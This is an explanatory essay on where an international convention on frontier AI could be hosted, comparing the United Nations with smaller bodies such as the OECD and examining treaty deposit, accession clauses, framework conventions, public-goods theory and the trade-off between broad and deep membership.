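# Where to place an international AI convention: the United Nations, a smaller organisation, and how other states could join later

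## What it means to place a treaty under an organisation, and how states join one

An international convention is a treaty among many states, and it binds the states that formally accept it. No convention yet deals specifically with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but some governments want common rules. In September 2026, 22 leaders, headed by Norway's and Finland's, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which calls for mandatory testing and a possible new international institution. A treaty setting such rules would need a host, an organisation under which governments negotiate, adopt or administer it. The obvious candidates are the United Nations (UN), to which almost every state belongs, and a smaller body such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies.

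The choice of host matters because most of a convention's likely provisions would require continuous work. Governments could agree that no company may release a frontier model until qualified outsiders have tested it. They could commit to sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They could set capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability (in breaking into computer systems, for example) at which extra duties begin or states must meet. They could also provide for verification, meaning ways for states to check that others are keeping their promises. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, who work with the Institute for Law & AI, lists other possible provisions, including bans on certain uses, joint research and arrangements for sharing the benefits of AI. Somebody would have to receive the incident reports, revise the thresholds as models improve, and decide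 which evaluators qualify.

### Four senses of "under the United Nations"

Someone who wants an AI treaty "under the UN" may want states to negotiate it there, a UN organ to adopt it, the UN Secretary-General to keep it, or UN staff to run it. Many treaties have only one or two of these features.

Negotiating a treaty at the UN means that the organisation convenes the talks. For example, the General Assembly, where each UN member has one vote, called the conference that wrote the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties. Delegates met in Vienna in the spring of 1968 and again in 1969, and the conference adopted the text itself. The Assembly has also often adopted, by resolution, a text that one of its own bodies negotiated, according to the United Nations' *Handbook of Final Clauses*. Adoption settles the wording, but no state has accepted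 any duty at that point.

Deposit is a narrower matter. The depositary is the state or official that keeps the original text, receives signatures and formal acceptances, checks that they are in order and informs the other states. The UN Secretary-General does this for more than 550 treaties, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, and must do it impartially. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines is linked to the UN mainly through deposit. Delegates concluded it in Oslo, at a conference outside the UN, and opened it for signature in Ottawa before moving the signing to New York. The General Assembly commended the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons to states, but the treaty's drafters chose the governments of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States as depositaries. Having several depositaries helped during the cold war, when some negotiators wanted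 every state to join but refused to recognise certain governments.

The UN's lawyers treat the depositary's work as separate from administering a treaty. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the Secretary-General both kinds of duty, so the legal office divided them between its Treaty Section, which acts as depositary, and a separate division for ocean affairs, which handles administration. A 1998 agreement on technical standards for vehicles created two registers of regulations, and the UN's Legal Counsel took the view that sending out notices about them was administration, a job for the staff of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe rather than the depositary. By that reasoning, a state that deposited its acceptance of an AI convention in New York would be dealing with a record-keeper. Nobody there would read incident reports or track which models had crossed a threshold unless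 the parties gave that task to a named office and paid for it.

A group that wrote an AI treaty on its own could not assume that the UN Secretary-General would even keep the treaty's records. His policy is to accept treaties of worldwide interest that the General Assembly adopted or a UN-convened conference concluded, along with those of the UN's regional commissions. The UN's lawyers cite limited staff and reluctance to displace other organisations in their own fields. Negotiators from outside the UN have to ask him first, and there are exceptions to the policy. If he does not agree, the state that hosted the conference customarily keeps the treaty.

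The same four questions apply to the OECD or any other host, and the host need not be a large organisation. In an earlier review, *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos distinguish organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, from small secretariats that serve a single treaty and from informal groups such as the G7. The G7 could draft a convention, but it has no permanent staff, so another body would have to run it.

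### From negotiation to withdrawal

The Vienna Convention sets default rules for each stage of a treaty's life, and negotiators can replace most of them. It has 119 parties, meaning states for which it is in force, but lawyers treat many of its rules as a record of customary law, which applies to states generally.

Every state has the capacity to make treaties, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not entitle a state to join talks that others convene. Article 9 requires all the states that drew up a text to agree to its adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. If a treaty is adopted within an organisation, that organisation's rules take precedence, so the choice of host affects how many governments it takes to block a text. Under a consensus rule, any participating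 state can block it by formally objecting.

Signature comes next. In most multilateral treaties it does not yet bind the state, but under Article 18 a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. A signatory formally accepts the treaty by ratifying it, and the time between signature and ratification allows governments to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Even after a vote in parliament, the state must still hand its instrument of ratification to the depositary, generally with no deadline for doing so.

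A treaty then enters into force once enough states have accepted it. Unless the text says otherwise, every negotiating state has to accept first, so one slow legislature could hold up all the others. Drafters usually avoid this by setting a threshold, which can be based on states' share of an activity as well as their number. The founders of the International Copper Study Group in 1989 required states that together accounted for at least 80 per cent of trade in copper; a similar body for jute set the figure at 60 per cent. Drafters of an AI convention could in principle use shares of advanced computing capacity. The first parties would then not have to restrict their own companies while the leading developers operated elsewhere, but one or two large states could keep the treaty out of force indefinitely. States in a hurry can also apply a treaty provisionally, which means following it before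 it is in force, and can stop by giving notice.

A state that did not sign a treaty can join it by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification and takes only one step, depositing a formal instrument. The treaty's drafters decide when accession opens. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change opened for accession the day after signature closed, whereas states can accede to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only once it is in force, which still has not happened. An acceding state may also make reservations, which are statements that exclude or change how particular provisions apply to it, unless the treaty forbids them or they would contradict its purpose. The statute of the International Criminal Court forbids all reservations.

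A state that joins late has no say over the original text, but like every contracting state it may take part in negotiating amendments. Under the default rule, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. A state that joins after an amendment has taken effect joins the amended treaty, but the original terms govern its relations with any party that rejected the amendment. Article 41 also allows some parties to go further among themselves, provided that the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties keep their rights and the change does not undermine the treaty's purpose. Half a dozen parties to a universal AI convention might use this to adopt stricter testing than the others would accept.

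A party may withdraw from a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. A treaty does not lapse merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force.

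### Consent, and the three accession clauses

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. Article 35 requires a non-party to accept obligations expressly and in writing, but the law presumes that a state assents to rights unless it indicates otherwise. The parties to an AI convention could therefore offer outsiders access to test results, for example, without waiting for a formal reply. A treaty rule can also come to bind non-parties if it becomes customary law, but that depends on the practice of many states. Until then, a convention among twenty governments places no duty on a twenty-first, even if the most capable models come from that country. The twenty could change only how they themselves deal with it.

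Article 15 gives states no general right to join a treaty. A state can accede only if the treaty provides for it, the negotiating states agreed to it in some other way, or all the parties later agree to it. If the founding group (the states that write a treaty and bring it into force) has not agreed on accession, in the treaty or otherwise, any party can block a new state from joining.

Accession clauses come in three common forms. The most open admits any state. The mines convention and the 1990 convention on migrant workers both use this "all States" formula, and environmental treaties often extend it to regional economic organisations, which allows the European Union to join in its own name. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a state. The Secretary-General regards that question as outside his competence as depositary, and since 1973 he has followed the General Assembly's practice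 and, where advisable, asked for its opinion. The UN's lawyers state that he will not accept instruments from Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Taiwan could not join a convention that has him as depositary.

An older variant, the "Vienna formula", avoids the argument by listing who qualifies: members of the UN or its specialised agencies, parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice, and any other state that the General Assembly invites. Diplomats devised it during cold-war disputes over governments such as those of East Germany and North Korea. The drafters of the 1992 climate convention still used a version of it. In practice it is nearly as open as the first formula.

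Under the second form of clause, a state joins at the invitation of the existing parties. For example, Villalobos and Maas point out that the Council of Europe's convention on AI is open to outsiders only with the parties' unanimous consent. Founders can use such a clause to check whether an applicant has the laws and technical staff to keep its promises before admitting it. They can also use it to block an applicant over an unrelated dispute, and under a unanimity rule a single founder can do this.

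Under the third form, a state's right to join depends on its relationship with an organisation. The 1998 vehicle agreement admits members of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, regional economic organisations that those members have set up, and countries that the commission admits in a consultative capacity. It is a treaty under the UN in several of the senses above, but most states have no automatic right to join it. Placing a treaty at the UN is a separate choice from opening it to all states, and a small organisation could also sponsor a treaty open to everyone. Where the clause follows the organisation's membership, a state's access depends on admission decisions that the organisation may have made long ago, for reasons unrelated to AI.

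Even an open accession clause can set conditions. A state that joins the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons must accept at least two of its protocols at the same time. The protocol on child soldiers requires each new party to deposit a binding declaration of its minimum age for voluntary recruitment. An AI convention could likewise require every new party to name the national authority that will test models and report incidents. This condition would apply equally to all applicants, and existing parties could not use it to veto any of them.

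### General duties first, details later

Drafters can also spread commitments over time by using a framework convention, in which the parties accept general duties first and add detailed protocols later. Villalobos and Maas say it normally includes three kinds of clause. The first sets the objectives. The second sets broad commitments, such as to take measures or develop policies towards those objectives. These commitments are vague, but they bind the parties from entry into force. The third kind of clause sets up institutions, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat.

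A protocol is a treaty in its own right, which states accept separately, and most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention. A government can therefore accept the general duties, take its seat at the conference, and wait to see a protocol on model testing before deciding whether to join it. Vague duties provoke less opposition at home and abroad, which makes the first step easier. Villalobos and Maas, drawing on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, add that parties gain some assurance of a place in later negotiations. A country that had no part in writing the parent text could still help to write the specific rules.

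The two-step design is particularly appealing for a technology whose risks are uncertain. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so a single detailed agreement written in haste might fix the wrong rules for decades. Leaving the details to protocols lets the parties wait for better evidence. The drawback is delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. The two protocols to the biodiversity convention that Villalobos and Maas cite took ten and twenty-one years. Delay is not inevitable, since the interval for the ozone treaties was only about four months. Nele Matz-Lück, a scholar of international law whom they discuss, argues that governments resort to a framework when they are already deadlocked, and that the deadlock then carries over into the protocols. If she is right, it is unfair to compare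 a framework with a swift and detailed treaty, since the same governments could not have agreed on one. The delay would still matter, however, if dangerous models arrived before the first protocol.

Another weakness of vague duties is that reluctant governments can treat them as all that is required, even though willing ones can do more. Villalobos and Maas therefore prefer a hybrid, in which the parent convention covers a wide field but already contains firm rules wherever states agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, with detailed duties on moving waste across borders and liability left for a later protocol. For AI, the parent text might cover incident reporting and leave capability thresholds and verification for later, although it is a guess which of these issues governments could agree on first.

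The accession clause of a framework convention also affects more agreements than that of an ordinary treaty, because most protocols admit only parties to the parent convention. The founders' choice of clause therefore determines which states can take on the detailed duties years later. If they choose unanimous invitation, each founder can veto a new state's entry to the convention, and so to protocols that have not yet been drafted.

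## The argument that the United Nations is the natural home

The argument for the UN is that it is already responsible for human rights and for global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country whether or not it has paid for them. Advanced AI affects both, so the UN should host the treaty. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, gave a shorter version to TIME in 2023, when he described the UN as uniquely universal, experienced with new technologies and so well placed to host an AI treaty. Each step of the argument has some merit, but the weakest is the inference that the UN should host the treaty because it is responsible for these areas.

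### Whose duty the Charter creates

The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, lists "promoting and encouraging respect for human rights" among the UN's purposes in Article 1(3). Article 13 requires the General Assembly to start studies and make recommendations to help realise human rights and, separately, to encourage "the progressive development of international law and its codification". Article 55 commits the UN to promoting "universal respect for, and observance of, human rights", along with solutions to international economic, social and health problems. In Article 56, the member states pledge "joint and separate action in co-operation with the Organization" to achieve those aims.

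The duty is therefore split between the UN, which must study, recommend and promote, and its members, which must act. These articles do not allow the General Assembly to order a government to protect anyone, and Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council is enforcing its decisions. UN organs have read the pledge in much the same way. *Article 56*, a UN legal record of how those organs used the provision in the 1970s, treats it as a promise by member states. In a 1971 resolution included in the record, the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of elected member states, recalled the pledge and affirmed that governments had the main responsibility for better social conditions.

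The Charter's human rights provisions were deliberately vague, according to Thomas Buergenthal in *The Normative and Institutional Evolution of International Human Rights*. Some smaller countries wanted a bill of rights in the Charter, but the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Britain all had serious human rights problems of their own and would not accept strong commitments. The countries agreed to promote rights without defining them, and only the ban on discrimination was unambiguous.

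The duty became firmer as the UN applied it. In 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding but partly defined the Charter's phrase. Newly independent states then pressed the UN to act against apartheid, and in 1967 the Economic and Social Council authorised the UN's human rights commission to study consistent patterns of violations. Buergenthal argues that a government responsible for such a pattern could not claim to be promoting human rights and was therefore breaching the Charter. In his view, by the end of the 1960s no state could still maintain that the Charter imposed no human rights obligations on it.

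The UN is responsible for human rights in the sense that it can set standards, investigate and criticise. Even this limited role took about two decades and a flagrant abuse to establish. The Charter alone would not give the UN power to inspect an AI company or stop a release.

### Public goods, and the countries needed to supply them

The phrase "global public goods" does not appear in the UN Charter, so supporters of the argument have to derive the UN's responsibility for such goods from its duty under Article 55 to promote solutions to international problems and from its task of maintaining peace.

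Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of watching a meteor shower. When the beneficiaries are countries, each is tempted to let the others pay. A state overcomes this problem at home by taxing its citizens, but Barrett points out that the UN has no power to tax and that membership is voluntary. The UN can therefore be responsible only for helping states organise themselves to provide public goods.

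How many states must take part depends on how their efforts combine. Suppose three countries put in efforts of 5, 3 and 1. The table shows how much protection, knowledge or clean air everyone would get in each of Barrett's three cases.

| How efforts combine | Amount supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest contributor sets the level | 1 | Eradicating a disease |
| Efforts add up | 9 | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
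| The single best effort sets the level | 5 | Inventing a vaccine |

Barrett later gave each type its own chapter in *Why cooperate?* (2007), under the names "weakest links", "aggregate efforts" and "single best efforts". The differences matter when choosing a host. One rich country may invent a vaccine on its own if the benefit to its people exceeds the cost. If no single country gains enough, a few can share the cost. Disease eradication fails if even one country does nothing, so the organisers need every country.

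The best reason for wide membership is that protection from a dangerous AI system looks mostly like the disease case. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-contributor good, because a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. Similarly, if one government lets a company release a model that can help strangers break into hospital networks or design such a pathogen, people elsewhere can use it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), nobody can recall it. Other countries can repair their software and stockpile vaccines, and Barrett expects governments in this position to spend more on limiting damage than on prevention, but they cannot remove the danger by testing their own models more strictly.

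Protection against accidents probably does not depend entirely on the weakest contributor. If it did, nine careful countries would achieve nothing while a tenth was careless. If, for illustration, ten countries each had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of letting a catastrophic system loose, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1 per cent, the total would fall to just under 3 per cent, and if the tenth did the same it would fall to about 1 per cent. The nine would gain a great deal by acting without the tenth, although about two-thirds of the remaining risk would then come from the country that stayed out.

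The value of wide membership also depends on which countries could undermine the convention by staying out. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that the United States, China and the European Union have more than half of the world's most powerful data centres, while more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. A country without one adds little today by promising to test frontier models, since nobody could build one there. Its membership would matter more if developers moved abroad to escape the rules, if criminals ran published models from its territory, or if the cost of building a dangerous model fell far enough. The case for wide membership therefore depends partly on how quickly these capabilities spread.

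Some of the work does not need many countries, because once one group finds a reliable way to test or control a model, everyone can use it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), researchers proposed a joint safety project and noted that AI safety, as a public good, may attract too little money by default. They expected governments such as those of the United States and Britain to lead it, with AI companies and civil society groups. Ryan Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that a research centre of this kind might work better as a project of like-minded, technologically advanced states.

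### Treaties and the weakest contributor

Barrett doubts that a treaty is the right instrument for a weakest-contributor good, because such a good requires every state to contribute and a treaty binds only the states that choose to join. That requirement is the reason for placing the treaty at the UN, but it is also a reason to doubt that a treaty will be enough.

The World Health Organization (WHO) can bind member governments that take no action, which an ordinary treaty cannot do. It is a specialised agency, meaning a separate organisation with its own founding treaty that works with the UN under an agreement. Under its constitution, health regulations that its assembly adopts bind every member that does not explicitly reject them. States could give an AI agency the same power, although they would first have to join the agency. This method also does not guarantee strong rules. Barrett notes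 that Chinese authorities broke no regulation when they kept the SARS outbreak secret, because the rules then in force required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

The WHO's campaign against smallpox shows that such a good also requires reliable funding. According to the figures Barrett uses, eradication needed about $100 million in outside help over roughly ten years and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease by themselves, and the affected countries still paid two-thirds of the costs within their borders. A vote of the WHO's assembly made about a third of the outside money compulsory, but voluntary gifts were small and slow to arrive. An AI convention might face the same difficulty once it reached countries without trained evaluators or secure data centres.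 A host that can charge its members, as the UN can under Article 17 of the Charter, would have an advantage over a group that relied on donations.

### What governments have said about AI at the UN

Governments have already accepted at the UN that AI affects human rights. The main text is General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. UN News (2024) reported that the United States led the drafting, that more than 120 other states backed the text, and that it was the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI.

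The resolution names dangers from badly designed or malicious systems, including discrimination, interference with privacy, accidents and greater threats from malicious actors. Paragraph 5 calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Paragraph 6 encourages governments to have risks identified and tested before a system goes into use, and to support ways for users and outsiders to report faults and incidents. These two measures are early versions of duties that an AI convention might contain.

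They are not duties yet, though. The Charter allows the Assembly only to recommend on such matters, and the resolution "encourages" and "calls upon" governments to act in line with their own priorities. It applies only to non-military AI, so a government could support all of it and still build any AI its armed forces wanted. It is also mostly about development, with many provisions on poorer countries' access to computing power, skills and technology. The public goods it mentions are digital ones that help countries to use AI. The passage on accidents and malicious actors comes closest to treating safety as something countries provide to one another.

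At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as linking AI governance to the UN's development goals, human rights and fairness between countries. The Compact carried forward proposals from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an expert advisory body that the Secretary-General had set up in 2023. According to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the report found that governments, companies and international organisations had produced hundreds of guides and sets of principles, but that no framework was both comprehensive and representative, and only a few states took an active part in the main efforts.

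The advisory body's recommendations were modest. The terms of reference that TIME obtained in 2023 had invited it to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but according to Camelli and de Mooij, its final report called for an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Member states endorsed both in the Compact, and when they created the dialogue, they made it a forum for exchanging views, not for negotiating. They have thus given the UN a role in discussing AI and assessing the evidence, but have not claimed that a treaty should come from the UN.

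These texts give stronger support to the claim that AI affects human rights than to the claim about public goods. The two claims also tend to concern different systems. Nabil separates the risks of autonomous weapons, of facial recognition and surveillance, and of unequal access to AI, and argues that each needs its own kind of institution. A government that tracks dissidents with facial recognition violates the rights of people in its own territory, and the harm need not cross a border. A dangerous frontier model can harm people everywhere without doing anything a court would recognise as a rights violation until it is too late to prevent the harm. The two concerns overlap, since a catastrophe would deprive people of the right to life, among others. But the Charter's clearest language is on human rights, which best fits a treaty on surveillance or discrimination. A treaty on frontier models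 has to rely mainly on public goods, which the Charter does not mention.

### From responsibility to hosting

The Charter gives some support to the final step. Under Article 62, the Economic and Social Council may prepare draft conventions for the General Assembly and call international conferences on economic, social and related matters. Article 59 comes closest to a mandate, since it requires the UN to start negotiations among the states concerned, "where appropriate", to create any new specialised agency needed to achieve the aims of Article 55. If safe AI is one of those aims, the UN has a duty at least to consider whether the world needs an agency for it.

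These provisions enable the UN to host a convention, but they do not give it an exclusive right to do so. The words "may" and "where appropriate" leave the decision to governments. The pledge in Article 56 covers separate as well as joint action, so a group of states that wrote a sound AI treaty elsewhere and kept the UN informed could reasonably claim to be honouring it.

States have often placed much of the enforcement of human rights outside the UN, although this is the subject on which the UN's responsibility is clearest. The European Convention on Human Rights took effect in 1953, thirteen years before the General Assembly adopted its two general human rights covenants, and Buergenthal writes that the European court became important in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which oversees one of the covenants, began work only in the mid to late 1970s. An American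 convention with a commission and a court came into force in 1978, and African institutions followed after 1986. Many of the governments that joined these regional systems had pledged in the Charter to work with the UN on human rights.

A defender of the UN can answer that it set the standards and the regional bodies applied them. There is much truth in this. Buergenthal traces the whole development to the Charter and describes how the Universal Declaration came to spell out what the Charter required of every member. But this answer supports giving the UN responsibility for the content of the rules while other bodies run the courts, which is different from showing that the UN is the natural home for the whole system.

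A better reply is that regional courts work because governments owe human rights duties mostly to the people under their control. A European court can protect Europeans without help from Asia. Protection from a dangerous AI system cannot be divided by region in this way, so the example of regional courts weakens the human rights half of the argument much more than the public goods half.

The record on public goods is mixed too. The March of Dimes, a private American charity, paid for research on both main polio vaccines, which doctors used around the world. European governments set up CERN, the particle physics laboratory, by a treaty of their own in 1953. The World Trade Organization, which is not a UN agency, runs the system for settling trade disputes. But arrangements outside the UN can also fail. Barrett's cases include the fiscal pact among the euro countries, which broke down in late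 2003 when its members did not carry out their threat to punish one another.

By contrast, the WHO eradicated smallpox, and other specialised UN agencies write common standards for aviation, shipping and post. Pilots and air traffic controllers can talk to each other partly because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets the languages they must know. In these few examples, goods that a few countries could supply came from outside the UN, while goods that needed nearly everyone tended to come through its agencies. That pattern suggests a better premise than responsibility, which is that a host should have the members whose cooperation the good requires.

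The proposals for AI also draw on UN agencies. Robert Trager, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was a lead author of a 2023 proposal for an international organisation that would certify countries' regulation of AI and leave governments to regulate the companies. Members would close their markets to companies from countries that failed certification. Two of the organisations that inspired the idea, those for civil aviation and shipping, are UN agencies, but Trager told TIME that the UN was not the only forum worth considering. Nabil grants that near-universal membership is the UN's special advantage but opposes a single global AI agency and would rather existing UN bodies took up AI within their own fields.

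### The argument from consent

Another argument for the UN is that people exposed to a serious risk should have a say in the rules that control it. Advanced AI exposes people in every country to such a risk, and most of them live in countries where nobody builds it. The UN is the only general-purpose organisation in which nearly every country has a seat. Because this argument does not depend on responsibility, it would give the UN a claim to host the convention even if the Charter had never mentioned human rights.

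Camelli and de Mooij accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that the UN has more legitimacy because it includes everyone. They think rules set by a club of states or by the market would reflect the power of the few countries and firms that lead in AI. They report that 118 countries take no part in existing international AI governance initiatives. They must mean initiatives outside the UN, since the UN members among those countries had a seat when the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265. If initiatives outside the UN set the rules, the 118 governments would have to live with rules they had no part in writing.

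The usual objection is that the UN represents states rather than people. Under Article 18 of the Charter, India, with more than 1.4 billion people, has one vote in the General Assembly, as does Tuvalu, with around 10,000. Most decisions need only a majority of the members voting. If all 193 voted, the 97 least populous could outvote the rest, despite having only a small fraction of the world's population. Many governments also do not answer to their own people, and an unelected ruler's vote is weak evidence that the country's people consent.

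This objection is sound but limited, because a populous country that lost a vote on a treaty's wording could still decline to join. Any smaller host would represent people even less equally. India and China are not members of the OECD, so an OECD text would be written without the governments of about a third of humanity unless its members invited them. Unequal votes are a reason to change how the UN decides, for example by requiring a majority of population as well as of states, but hardly a reason to prefer a body where most people's governments have no vote.

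A seat may also give a country little influence. In another chapter of the same International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, Heather Baser found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations on global public goods or to carry out what others had agreed. Camelli and de Mooij argue that because a small number of companies control most frontier AI technology, smaller states may also have to bargain with firms as well as governments. To give meaningful consent, these countries would need money for expert delegations and access to technical evidence, wherever the talks took place.

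A state can have a right to a say without having a veto. In July 2023 Russia's deputy representative told the Security Council that his country opposed supranational oversight bodies for AI. If fairness required every exposed state to agree, one government with that view could deny protection to all the others. The argument from consent therefore supports giving these states a chance to speak, propose changes and join on equal terms, but it does not support a consensus rule. It also gives little reason to prefer one meeting place over another, provided that all the delegates can attend.

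### A role for the UN, or a claim to host

The argument from responsibility establishes that the UN has a role. Its members keep the human rights duties they have accepted even if they sign an AI treaty elsewhere, and its organs may study AI, recommend rules and judge any treaty against human rights standards. None of that requires the UN to host the negotiations or run the resulting body.

An organisation's claim to host the convention has to rest on its membership. If people everywhere are exposed to the risks, and their protection depends heavily on the least careful country, then any state must be able to join the treaty and have some influence once it does. The UN offers the widest membership from the start, but that is worth much less if the few governments with frontier developers stay away. A smaller organisation could start with those governments, and should then give other states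 an open accession clause and a real part in amending the rules. Either choice fails if it leaves out a country that could produce a dangerous system.

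## The argument for starting with fewer states

A few governments could write an AI treaty among themselves, bring it into force and invite the rest to join later. Supporters expect that this would let the founders act sooner, accept stricter duties, proceed without the consent of governments that oppose a treaty, and share sensitive information with less risk of a leak. These benefits depend on who the founders are. A small group gains little if one member refuses strict rules or if no member has a frontier developer to regulate.

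### Four benefits and their costs

Speed matters after the treaty enters into force as well as before. Many proposals would apply a treaty only to models above a certain level of training compute, which is the number of calculations used to train a model and a rough guide to how capable it will be. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports very different views on how often to revise the threshold. One proposal would have the parties meet at least once a year, while compute policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be needed every couple of months. Ten governments might manage to agree on revisions that often, but it is hard to imagine all 193 UN members doing so.

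Starting with fewer states is faster, but it weakens the convention's legitimacy. The founders move quickly partly because they have left out governments that would have objected, and those governments may later refuse to join for the same reasons. Founders can publish drafts, admit observers and let new parties propose amendments, but each of these steps uses up some of the time they saved.

Willing states can also accept stricter duties if they do not have to win over reluctant ones. The usual objection is that strict rules drive AI development to countries outside the treaty. If five countries require months of outside testing before a release and a sixth requires none, a company can run its next project from the sixth. Few countries now have the data centres for this, which gives the founders some protection. But a developer already outside the treaty does not need to move, and it can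 release its models sooner and win customers from competitors that are waiting for test results. The founders can respond by restricting trade with non-parties, as the governments behind the ozone treaty did.

The third benefit is a lower risk of a veto. Suppose a treaty requires every party to agree to each revision, and each government has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. Ten governments would all agree about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰), but 193 would do so only about 14 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁹³). Real objections are not independent, because governments follow their allies, and a UN conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against requiring consensus among many states than against using the UN. Governments that lose their veto can also write their own rules elsewhere. China has already backed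 an AI organisation based in Shanghai, and two treaties with different members and tests could leave developers free to choose the easier one.

The need to share sensitive information may be the best reason to keep a group small. A test report on a dangerous model might explain how the model helped a tester break into a power station's network. Governments would hesitate to send that report to 193 countries, some of which run hacking operations. However, a hospital in a country outside the treaty may use the same vulnerable software. Under the treaty, members could send warnings and fixes to every country but share the details of an attack with only a few. This would not remove the suspicion that a group with shared secrets is really a military alliance, and that suspicion would make rivals more likely to form their own.

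### Breadth against depth

Political scientists call the choice between many members and strict duties a trade-off between breadth and depth. Suppose five states are considering a common rule on testing frontier models, with strictness measured from 0 (no rule) to 10. The strictest rule each would accept is 10 for State A, 9 for B, 8 for C, 4 for D and 2 for E.

If all five states must agree, they will settle on 2, because E will refuse anything higher. If A, B and C found the treaty by themselves, they can agree on 8. If D and E join later and the parties decide by majority vote, the rule stays at 8, the median of the five values. D and E want to lower it, but A, B and C can outvote them. A and B would like to raise it, but C would side with D and E.

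In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that an organisation which begins with the states most willing to cooperate, and admits others in stages, can reach deeper cooperation than one that starts with every state. The same states can end up in the treaty either way, but the order in which they join changes what the treaty requires of them.

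The result depends on D and E joining at 8, when they would originally have accepted no more than 4 and 2 respectively, so something has to change their minds. The founders might make compliance easier by developing reliable tests, or a serious accident might persuade D and E that strict rules are worth accepting. Staying outside might also become less attractive, for instance because the founders restrict trade with non-members. If nothing changes, the treaty covers only three states at 8, and D and E are not bound by it.

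The founders also have to keep their majority. If two more states that want a rule of 3 join, the seven limits are 10, 9, 8, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The median is now 4, and four of the seven parties can vote to loosen the rule. The founders can guard against this by requiring a two-thirds vote to loosen the rule. Five of the seven would then have to agree, so the rule would hold until six of nine parties wanted it looser. The founders have to write such voting rules into the treaty to override the default rule on amendments.

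A two-thirds rule protects the founders' strict rules by limiting what new parties can change. This conflicts with the argument from consent, which holds that new parties should have a real say. The conflict is smaller if the founders require two-thirds only for loosening safety rules and let a simple majority decide other matters, such as how to share the benefits of AI.

Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If states may take on different duties, a reluctant state can join with a light duty and the others need not lower theirs. In the example, the five states could commit to 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2.

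The next table compares the four outcomes, assuming that a state outside the treaty has no rule at all.

| Arrangement | Strictness in A, B, C, D, E | Total | Weakest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree on one rule | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Only A, B and C join | 8, 8, 8, 0, 0 | 24 | 0 |
| A, B and C found the treaty; D and E join at 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 | 8 |
| Each state accepts its own limit | 10, 9, 8, 4, 2 | 33 | 2 |

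The best arrangement depends on which of Barrett's cases applies. When states' efforts add up, three strict states do much better than five lax ones (24 against 10). When the weakest contributor sets the level of protection, as with a dangerous model that anyone can download, the lax treaty among all five is better (2 against 0). Starting small is therefore riskiest for the kind of danger that makes wide membership valuable, unless the other states eventually join. Protection against accidents falls between these two cases.

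Gilligan's reply is more useful for some AI duties than for others. A state with no frontier developer could promise to report incidents, protect whistleblowers or contribute money without reducing any other state's duties. Testing rules are harder to vary between states. If E tests lightly and its companies can sell everywhere, A's companies lose business to them, and A may no longer be willing to accept 10. A convention could therefore set one testing standard for every state that has frontier developers and lighter duties for the rest.

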